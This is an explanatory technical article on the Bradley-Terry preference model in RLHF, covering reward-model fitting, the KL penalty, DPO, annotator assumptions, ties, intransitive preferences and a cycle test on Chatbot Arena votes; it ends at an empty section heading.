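# The Bradley-Terry model in RLHF: its limits, and whether reasoning models can do without pairwise preference data

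## How pairwise comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. A statistical model turns many thousands of these marks into a numerical reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to increase the reward its answers receive. The statistical model is usually the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

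Developers rely on human judgement here because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. For some tasks, though, a program can supply the reward without an annotator, by checking the result of a calculation or running a piece of code. Since 2024 developers have used such checks to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The success of these models raises the question of whether language models still need pairwise preference data and the Bradley-Terry model.

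### From two responses to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that later work treats as standard. OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers by ordinary next-word prediction. This produced a starting model that answered questions in roughly the right form.

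In the simplest version of the comparison step, the model then produces two responses to a prompt and an annotator picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues instead showed annotators between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and asked for a ranking, which saves effort because one ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Each entry in the resulting dataset holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but not the annotator's reasons or how much better the preferred response was.

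A scalar reward model learns to reproduce those choices. To build one, a developer replaces the last layer of a language model (the one that gives probabilities for the next word) with a layer that outputs a single number. The network then takes a prompt and a response and returns a score.

In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, trains against the reward model. The policy writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. The reward model scores these responses without any person reading them, because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people could give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) estimates that using a learned reward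 model reduces the human interaction needed by roughly three orders of magnitude.

The recipe worked well for InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Some of the gain came from the written demonstrations, but far from all of it. Annotators still preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time when the alternative was a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on the demonstrations.

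### The Bradley-Terry formula

The reward model has to learn numbers from data that contain none. What connects the two is a rule for how likely an annotator is to prefer one response to another, given their scores. In the original form of the Bradley-Terry model each item has a positive strength p, and

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

so that an item three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so RLHF writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) and the formula becomes

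P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1.

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises it to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. At a gap of 1, A is 2.7 times as likely to win as to lose, and each further point multiplies those odds by 2.7 again. The score gap is therefore the log-odds of the preference, the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's.

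The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out a version of this formula in 1929 to rank chess players. The Elo rating system is a special case of it, on a scale where a one-point gap in score equals about 174 Elo points. Christiano and colleagues draw the same parallel with chess, treating responses as players and the annotator's verdict as the result of the game. The formula allows for an annotator sometimes picking the lower-scoring response, just as a weaker player sometimes wins, but people's choices may not follow this particular curve.

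### Fitting the scores

Fitting the model means choosing the network parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, and the network scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the rejected one in the first and 2 points higher in the second. It then assigns the annotators' choices probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.64. Better parameters would bring that product closer to 1.

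With tens of thousands of comparisons the product becomes vanishingly small. Taking its logarithm turns it into a sum, and flipping the sign makes lower values better. Averaged over the dataset, this is the training loss:

loss = −average of log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Lambert points out that maximising the average probability is a different problem from maximising the average log-probability. Only the second is maximum likelihood, and its logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. The table shows what one comparison contributes at different leads. The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the probability in the second column and measures how strongly that comparison influences the update to the network's parameters.

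| Lead of the preferred response | Probability given to the annotator's choice | Loss | Pull on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is about 130 times as large for a pair the network ranks wrongly by 2 points as for one it ranks correctly by 5. Training is therefore driven mainly by the comparisons the network still gets wrong. Correctly ranked pairs have less influence as their score gap grows, but they always have some, since the loss reaches zero only at an infinite gap.

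Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice. This assumption keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because the same response can appear in as many as eight pairs from one ranking. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

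To test how well reward models fit human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out. Two annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted an annotator's choices about as well as another annotator would have.

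### Why only differences matter

Adding 10 to every score changes neither the gaps between scores nor the predicted probabilities. The data therefore cannot determine a zero point, and developers choose one by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the average score of the demonstrations written by annotators was zero.

Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so we could add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt, not just one constant overall, and still fit the data equally well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. So if a poem scores 4 and an answer to a physics question scores 2, we can't conclude from the scores which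 is better.

Doubling every score changes a prediction of 73% to 88%, and the two can be distinguished if the data contains enough similar pairs. Fitting the model can therefore estimate how much better one response is, even though annotators only say which is better. The estimate is based on how often annotators disagree, and it relies on the logistic curve to convert that rate into a difference in scores.

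### Why comparisons and not ratings

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought the Bradley-Terry fit into deep reinforcement learning, using simulated robots and Atari games rather than language models. They considered asking annotators for marks out of ten and training the network to predict them, which might seem simpler, but used comparisons instead. A person watched two clips of a second or two each and said which showed better behaviour. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots came close to what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward. With 900, one robot learned to do backflips in under an hour, although that skill had no ready-made reward.

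The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They reported this from experience and did not measure it. In one experiment, they replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and trained one predictor on its comparisons and another on its exact reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made the totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The experiment shows that comparisons can make learning easier even when the judge makes no errors, but it did not test how well people use a rating scale.

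Comparisons still became the norm for language models. Many annotation interfaces ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training the reward model.

### Training the policy against the score

Once the reward model is ready, the policy could simply chase the highest score. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

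total reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model does. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give a response, the logarithm is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.3. The average log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the penalty is called the KL penalty.

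Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text annotators judged, because the reward model is accurate only on such text. It also preserves variety; without it, the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include it as of 2026.

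The penalised problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

which is the starting model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Take two responses that the starting model finds equally likely and that differ by 1 point. With β at 1, the best policy produces the better one 2.7 times as often, which is exactly the odds at which annotators would prefer it. With β at 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. The policy thus responds to the size of score gaps as well as to their order, and a weak penalty magnifies small gaps enormously.

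### Direct preference optimization

That solution also works in reverse, and this is the idea behind direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. For any policy one can ask which reward it would be optimal for. The answer is β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. DPO puts the log-ratio where the score used to stand in the loss, and trains the policy straight on the comparisons:

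loss = −average of log σ(β log [π(y_preferred|x) / π_ref(y_preferred|x)] − β log [π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)])

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It keeps the KL penalty implicitly, through the starting model's probabilities, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also explains. It also keeps the weighting in the table above, which gives pairs in the wrong order the most influence on training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the language model could degenerate. DPO takes much less compute than the full pipeline, and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct is among the well-known models trained with it. But it uses the same comparisons and still assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of a score difference, with the scores now computed from the policy itself.

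### Three meanings of "bypassing"

DPO doesn't use a reward model, but it still relies on all of the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions. Proposals to bypass preference data also need careful reading, because "bypassing" it can mean dropping the human annotators, the Bradley-Terry fit, or comparisons altogether.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces human annotators with an AI that reads two responses and a written principle, then picks the response that fits the principle better. Training still uses pairwise comparisons, usually with a Bradley-Terry fit. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI preference data have less noise but more bias than human preference data.

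Other methods keep the comparisons, whether from people or machines, but use them differently. Identity preference optimization, a variant of DPO, replaces the logistic link between preferences and scores with a different function. A reasoning judge departs further from the original design because it writes an assessment before giving a verdict and may never score either response.

Reward methods that don't use comparisons grade each response by itself. For example, a rule-based reward can give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a judge can check the response against a written rubric. People may still be involved, for instance in writing the rubric.

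The three kinds of removal can occur separately. In mathematics, for example, developers sometimes take a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, label the correct one "preferred", and train on the pair with DPO. No annotator has expressed a preference, but the data are still pairwise comparisons and the loss is still the Bradley-Terry loss.

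## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about people and their choices

Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. The Bradley-Terry model treats this disagreement as random and specifies how quickly the probability of choosing the lower-scored response falls as the gap between the two scores grows. The papers that introduced the model to RLHF did not explain what it assumes about annotators. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out assumptions that would justify it.

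### From personal bias to the logistic curve

Sun and colleagues assume that every response has a fixed true value, which nobody can observe. An annotator comparing two responses adds a personal bias to the true value of each and picks the response with the higher total. They also assume that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution.

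Write r for the true value and b for the bias. The annotator picks A when

r_A + b_A > r_B + b_B

which is the same as b_B − b_A < r_A − r_B. A quantity with a standard logistic distribution falls below any number t with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Setting t to r_A − r_B gives σ(r_A − r_B), the Bradley-Terry formula.

If the difference in bias follows a normal distribution instead, the same steps give

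P(A preferred to B) = Φ(r_A − r_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. For close contests the two models barely differ. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91%. They part company over large gaps. In a chain of five responses, each beating the next 75% of the time, the last beats the first once in 82 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 290 under Thurstone.

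*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) collects the many derivations of the formula in response to a question about why one should prefer the logistic curve. Sun and colleagues mention mathematical convenience and a better empirical fit, but the work they cite for this is about rating players in games, so it doesn't show which curve describes people comparing two chatbot answers.

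Adding a third response makes the assumptions stricter. The bias difference between A and C has to equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, but the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic. Sun and colleagues solve this by drawing each response's bias independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every response. The difference between two such draws is logistic. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley-Terry as the special case in which the perceived quality of every response follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. Under this assumption, a joke that half the annotators love and half hate can differ from a bland answer that everyone finds acceptable only in its average rating, not in how widely opinions of it vary.

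In this account, each annotator is perfectly consistent, and the randomness comes from which annotator the developer draws. Sun and colleagues note that the formula also follows if perceptions are fixed and each judgement is random. A predicted 70% could therefore mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A, or that each person would choose A 70% of the time. A developer who collects only one judgement per pair can't tell which is true.

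The assumption that a response has a fixed value can fail without causing problems. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies rising standards among people who judge language models, using models that stayed the same over many months. If people become harder to please and mark down both responses equally, the gap between the two stays the same. A change in standards causes problems when it affects some qualities more than others, for instance when readers tire of long answers but not of short ones.

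### Ranking chatbots and scoring responses

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, uses the Bradley-Terry model much as a chess federation would. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site fits one score per model to these votes (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Sun and colleagues report more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. By 22 November 2026 the site, now called Arena, had 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

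That volume lets the site measure very small differences. In November the leading model was 7 points ahead of the next, which on the Elo scale means winning about 51% of the time.

A reward model has far less data to fit. Here the "players" are responses, and annotators typically compare each one once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. (Rankings like InstructGPT's supply more pairs, but only among responses to the same prompt.) Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, roughly as many as sorting a list of N items. For 100,000 responses that is about a million comparisons, but the dataset has only 50,000. If every response had its own free score, the best fit to a single comparison would put the winner's score infinitely far above the loser's. Responses outside the dataset would have no score, although the purpose of a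 reward model is to score new responses.

Sports analysts have the same difficulty with a team that has yet to play, so they estimate its strength from features such as its line-up or funding. Statisticians extended Bradley-Terry in this way in 1973 by making the score a weighted sum of features. Fitting the model then becomes a logistic regression on the difference between two items' features. In a reward model, the features are an embedding, which is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and response. A neural network turns the embedding into a score. A comparison between two explanations of photosynthesis therefore adjusts the same weights that will score every other explanation. Sharing weights makes one comparison per response workable, but it requires the true value to depend on the text in a way that the embedding captures, which Bradley and Terry did not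 need to assume.

Sun and colleagues prove that the estimates from such a regression approach the true gaps in value as the number of comparisons grows. The proof requires the true value to change smoothly with the embedding, the network to be of a suitable size, and lopsided preferences to be rare. It guarantees little for datasets of realistic size, because the guaranteed rate of improvement slows as the embedding gets longer. With the thousands of dimensions that language models use, doubling the data would hardly lower the error bound.

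To estimate how large the gap between two responses' scores is, developers should compare responses that are fairly close. An error of one percentage point in the estimated preference probability shifts the estimated gap by about 0.04 when annotators are evenly split, but by about 1 when 99% of them agree.

The regression doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. But their annotator was itself a reward model, which can score any response. Whether people could consistently judge a poem against an answer about physics remains untested.

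### When comparison data fit the model

Instead of assuming true values, one can start from the comparisons and ask whether any set of scores would reproduce them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, do this. For a given prompt, let P(A, B) be the probability that a record in the dataset has A as the winner and B as the loser. They prove that the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly when there is a positive function h, assigning one number to each response, such that

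P(A, B) / P(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

for every pair that occurs in the data. The odds in each contest have to split into one factor for A and one for B, with nothing left over that depends on the combination. The logarithm of h is then the score.

Under the model, odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If only 80% of annotators actually prefer A to C, no set of scores can reproduce all three figures. The table shows the result of fitting the model in this case.

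| Comparison | Actual preference for the first | Fit, all pairs equally common | Fit, A–C ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 70% | 67% |
| B against C | 75% | 70% | 67% |
| A against C | 80% | 85% | 81% |

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the actual preference probabilities and the fitted ones. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training therefore ends at the Bradley-Terry distribution closest to the actual one in KL divergence. If the actual preferences fit the model, the two distributions are the same. Otherwise the fitted distribution is only an approximation, as in the table, where it gets every pair's probability wrong but keeps the order A, B, C.

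The average in that theorem counts each pair as often as it occurs in the dataset, which is why the last two columns differ. The annotators' preferences are the same in both, so the scores changed only because the choice of pairs did. For Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often the site showed that pair, which gives the ranking that would result if all pairs were shown equally often. The standard reward-model loss is a plain average without this correction.

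Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley-Terry model represents preferences exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two separate sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. Conversely, any preferences that fit Bradley-Terry could have come from a dataset produced this way, although the actual dataset may not have been.

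Human comparisons don't usually arise this way, because an annotator sees both responses and a mediocre one wins only if the other is worse. But synthetic comparisons can, for example if a developer takes every preferred response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. Bradley-Terry would then fit perfectly, but the score would measure how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given text. It would reward the strong model's verbal habits along with its good answers. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the scores measure what people value.

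In the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, how quickly a reward model learns the right order depends on the size of the true gaps between responses and on how well the comparisons connect the responses. Large gaps help because a moderate error can't reverse them. In a synthetic experiment with 16 items, the researchers spread the true scores evenly without changing their order, and a network trained on the resulting comparisons ranked the items more accurately, especially when data were scarce. Poor connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though good connectivity did not guarantee an accurate ranking. Close pairs are still useful for measuring the size of a gap, as noted earlier, but widely separated pairs are easier to put in order.

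### Ties and forced choices

The Bradley-Terry formula divides all the probability between "A is better" and "B is better", but people often want a third option. Chatbot Arena offers two, "tie" and "both are bad", and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that draws made up 30 to 40% of the votes in three datasets from the site. The model has no place for these votes, so analysts have to convert or discard them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, counts a tie as half a win for each side and drops the "both are bad" votes.

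Counting a tie as half a win pulls two chatbots' ratings together, which assumes that a draw shows equal strength. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption by skipping the rating update after each draw. The ratings then predicted later votes slightly better, by a relative 0.5 to 3% depending on the rating system, even though those votes included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but were almost unrelated to how close the two chatbots' ratings were. For example, two chatbots of very different ability will both give the correct capital of France. A reward model scores responses rather than chatbots, so for it such a tie is still good evidence that the two responses deserve the same score.

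Most datasets for reward models don't record ties, because annotators have to choose one response. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A user asks for help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The dataset labels the first as preferred, but across ten reward models trained on it, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.003.

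Liu and colleagues show that if annotators who see no difference between two responses choose at random, the fitted gap is smaller than the true one. If equally good responses would tie half the time, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77 and a gap of 2 to 1.61. Their formula treats each pair separately, and the shrunken gaps no longer add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires, since two gaps of 0.77 sum to 1.54 rather than 1.61. Forced choice can therefore push data away from the model even if every annotator behaves well. Annotators may also break ties by a superficial cue, such as length, and the fit would then record a preference for that cue.

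Statisticians extended the model to ties more than fifty years ago. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compare two versions, written here with the strengths p from the original Bradley-Terry formula:

- Rao and Kupper (1967) suppose that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. The chance that A wins becomes p_A / (p_A + νp_B), where a larger ν means more ties and ν = 1 gives back Bradley-Terry.
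- Davidson (1970) makes the chance of a tie proportional to √(p_A p_B). The chance that A wins is p_A / (p_A + p_B + 2ν√(p_A p_B)), and ν = 0 gives back Bradley-Terry.

Suppose Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's model are both set so that equal responses tie half the time. If A leads by 1 point, it wins 48% of the time and loses 11% under Rao and Kupper's model, compared with 39% and 14% under Davidson's. Of the two, only Davidson's keeps the ratio of wins to losses at p_A / p_B, as in Bradley-Terry.

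Developers commonly avoid the problem by discarding near-ties. When Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, it kept only pairs in which annotators rated one response as better or significantly better. Discarding ties makes sense with ordinary DPO, which performed worse when Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to the training data for translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO built on the two tie models could use the same pairs without that loss, and the ties kept the policy closer to its starting model. Liu and colleagues also report better results from a tie model than from plain Bradley-Terry. However, people did not label the ties in either study. Chen and colleagues selected pairs with nearly equal automatic scores, and Liu and colleagues used language models to label ties.

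### A correct order without correct probabilities

Even if all of this is true, one can still defend the usual practice. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to score A above B whenever A is truly better, a property they call order consistency. On their view, it doesn't need to predict how often annotators will prefer A to B. Suppose a developer samples 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. In the table above, the fitted probabilities were wrong for every pair, but best-of-N would still have chosen A.

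Order consistency needs much weaker assumptions about people. Annotators have to be right at least half the time, and more often as the true gap between two responses grows, but the curve relating accuracy to that gap need not be logistic. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model both meet this condition. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators will, with high probability, also agree with the true order. But the theorem applies only above 85% agreement, and InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72% of annotators' choices.

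If a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, a simpler method might be enough. Sun and colleagues split the pairs, labelled each response as a winner or a loser, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the embedding. They used the classifier's log-odds of "winner" as the reward. This method doesn't fit a Bradley-Terry model, but its labels still come from pairwise comparisons.

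They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They labeled the data with an existing reward model and added errors so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, and checked the choice against the existing model's scores. The classifiers did better overall and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

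Bradley-Terry lost to the cruder classifiers even though the simulated annotators made errors along a logistic curve, as the model assumes. One guide to realistic noise is InstructGPT, whose annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each pair has one right answer and annotators err independently, about 16% of their labels were wrong, which is in the range that favours classifiers. The runs do not show how either method performs when human choices follow some other pattern.

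They also tested only best-of-N, since training a policy with PPO in every set-up would have taken too much compute. The defence works best for best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a policy trained with a KL penalty also responds to the size of the gaps between them. Suppose the starting model finds three responses equally likely, their scores are 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty strength is 1. The best policy then gives the third response 67% of the time. If that response scored 30 instead of 3, the order would be the same, but the policy would give it practically always. Pukdee and colleagues also point to recent findings that rewards with high variance are more effective for training language models, and variance depends on the size of the gaps too. A correct order is therefore not enough for reinforcement learning. Order consistency also assumes that a true order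 exists, and there is none if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

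## Preferences that no single score can represent

Suppose annotators compare three responses and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60% to 40%. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, because whichever response is ranked first loses to one of the others. Preferences that form a cycle like this are called intransitive.

A 60% preference has log-odds of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Going round the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds add up to about 1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model each of them would be a difference between two scores, and those differences always cancel:

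(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. A reader of those scores would wrongly conclude that annotators have no preference, and collecting more comparisons would not correct the mistake. Equal scores also don't train the policy to favor any of the three responses, so with a KL penalty it keeps producing them in the starting model's proportions.

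### How majorities come to run in a circle

A cycle doesn't require any annotator to be inconsistent. Suppose a fifth of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a fifth rank them B, C, A, a fifth rank them C, A, B, and the rest choose at random. The first and third groups choose A over B, as do half of the random choosers, for a total of 60%. By the same count, 60% choose B over C and 60% choose C over A.

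Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, which is Condorcet's voting paradox. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces the idea back to Ramon Llull and proposes the same explanation for cyclic preferences in language models: a single model may behave like a mixture of several consistent orderings. Replacing people with AI annotators therefore doesn't rule out cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have long disagreed about whether individual people have intransitive preferences. That disagreement hardly matters for RLHF, since developers pool preferences from many annotators.

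### A test for whether scores exist

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, turns the sum above into a general test. When the comparisons connect all the responses, some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. The cancellation just shown proves the "only if" direction. For the "if" direction, we can give one response a score of 0 and score each other response by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the one scored 0. If every cycle sums to zero, all chains from the same response give the same total, so the scores are consistent.

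This is the factorisation condition of Pukdee and colleagues in logarithmic form. Preferences with a clear order can also violate it. In the earlier example with majorities of 75%, 75% and 80%, the preferences contain no cycle, but the log-odds sum to 0.81 instead of 0.

### Close calls and overlooked differences

Xing's explanation for such failures is that annotators notice some differences more easily than others. In this model,

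log-odds of preferring A to B = η + β(R_A − R_B)

R is the value a response would have for an annotator who had worked through everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how much the difference in value affects the choice. The default η covers influences unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking the first response or the more familiar format. Xing borrows the idea from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the effort of gathering information against the benefit of choosing well.

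A 60% vote for one response can come from a value gap of 0.4 with β at 1, or from a gap of 4 with β at 0.1. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a gap of 0.4. The second case could arise when one program has a security hole that takes twenty minutes to find and annotators spend two minutes on each pair. If they paid full attention (β at 1), they would choose the better response 98% of the time.

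If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the Bradley-Terry model still fits, because every score shrinks by the same factor. A default can also fit the model perfectly. If annotators favour a familiar format to the same degree in every comparison, the format adds a constant to the score of any response that uses it, and the cycle test can't detect it. But when attention varies from pair to pair, the log-odds are usually no longer additive.

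Low attention also makes each vote less informative. Xing proves that when the signal is weak, the number of votes needed to tell which of two responses is better grows with the inverse square of attention, β, so halving attention quadruples the votes required.

### Right majorities, wrong ranking

In Xing's example, the majority favours the better response in every pair, yet the fitted scores put the responses in the wrong order. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. For a small positive number ε, attention is ε for A against B, ε/2 for A against C, and 5ε for B against C. B and C might be two versions of the same explanation, with a glaring mistake in C, while A takes a different approach that is harder to compare with either.

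Multiplying each value gap by its attention gives log-odds of ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C. Bradley-Terry scores require the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A to sum to zero. Here they sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores fit exactly.

For small log-odds the logistic curve is almost straight, and the Bradley-Terry fit reduces to least squares. If all pairs are equally common and C's score is set at 0, the fit minimises

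(r_A − r_B − ε)² + (r_A − ε)² + (r_B − 5ε)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε. The solution is r_A = (8/3)ε and r_B = (10/3)ε, so B scores higher than A.

The reversal doesn't depend on ε being tiny. The table shows the exact fit at ε = 0.4.

| Comparison | True value gap | Attention | Votes for the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
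| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

When all pairs are equally common, the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. It ranks B above A because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. B's average is higher because it includes a comparison in which the difference was easy to see.

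Sun and colleagues' argument for order consistency doesn't cover this example, because the annotators are less accurate when the true gap is larger. They are right 88% of the time about a gap of 1 but only 60% of the time about a gap of 2. Best-of-N sampling with these scores would choose B.

Attention alone, however, can't produce cyclic majorities. Without defaults, every comparison in Xing's model either favours the more valuable response or splits evenly. The 60% cycle at the start of this section can arise only from pooled orderings or from defaults that differ from pair to pair.

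### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the cycle test to 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then keeping the largest connected group, left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder.

Any finite set of votes has some cyclic share by chance. To estimate how much, Xing simulated 2,000 datasets of the same size in which a Bradley-Terry model was exactly true. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was 4.2% in the real votes. If the model were true, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

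The misfit is real but very small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for sampling noise. Predicting an even split when the true figure is 52% or 53% loses about as much. The loss for the 60% cycle is much larger, at 0.029 bits.

The result holds whether the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200, but it weakens to p = 0.06 if ties are counted as half-wins. The excess was largest on coding prompts, where judging quality plausibly takes the most attention, but there were too few votes to establish this (p = 0.088).

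Another possible cause, besides inattention, is that the votes pool many prompts and many visitors, which Xing notes can itself create cycles. One chatbot may be best at code and another at poetry, so their overall results could fail the test even if the preferences on each prompt would pass it. A reward model compares responses to the same prompt, so pooling prompts would not affect it, though pooling annotators still would. Tests on Arena votes therefore reject an exact set of scores for chatbots, but they don't show how often the problem affects reward models.

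### Modelling preferences without a score

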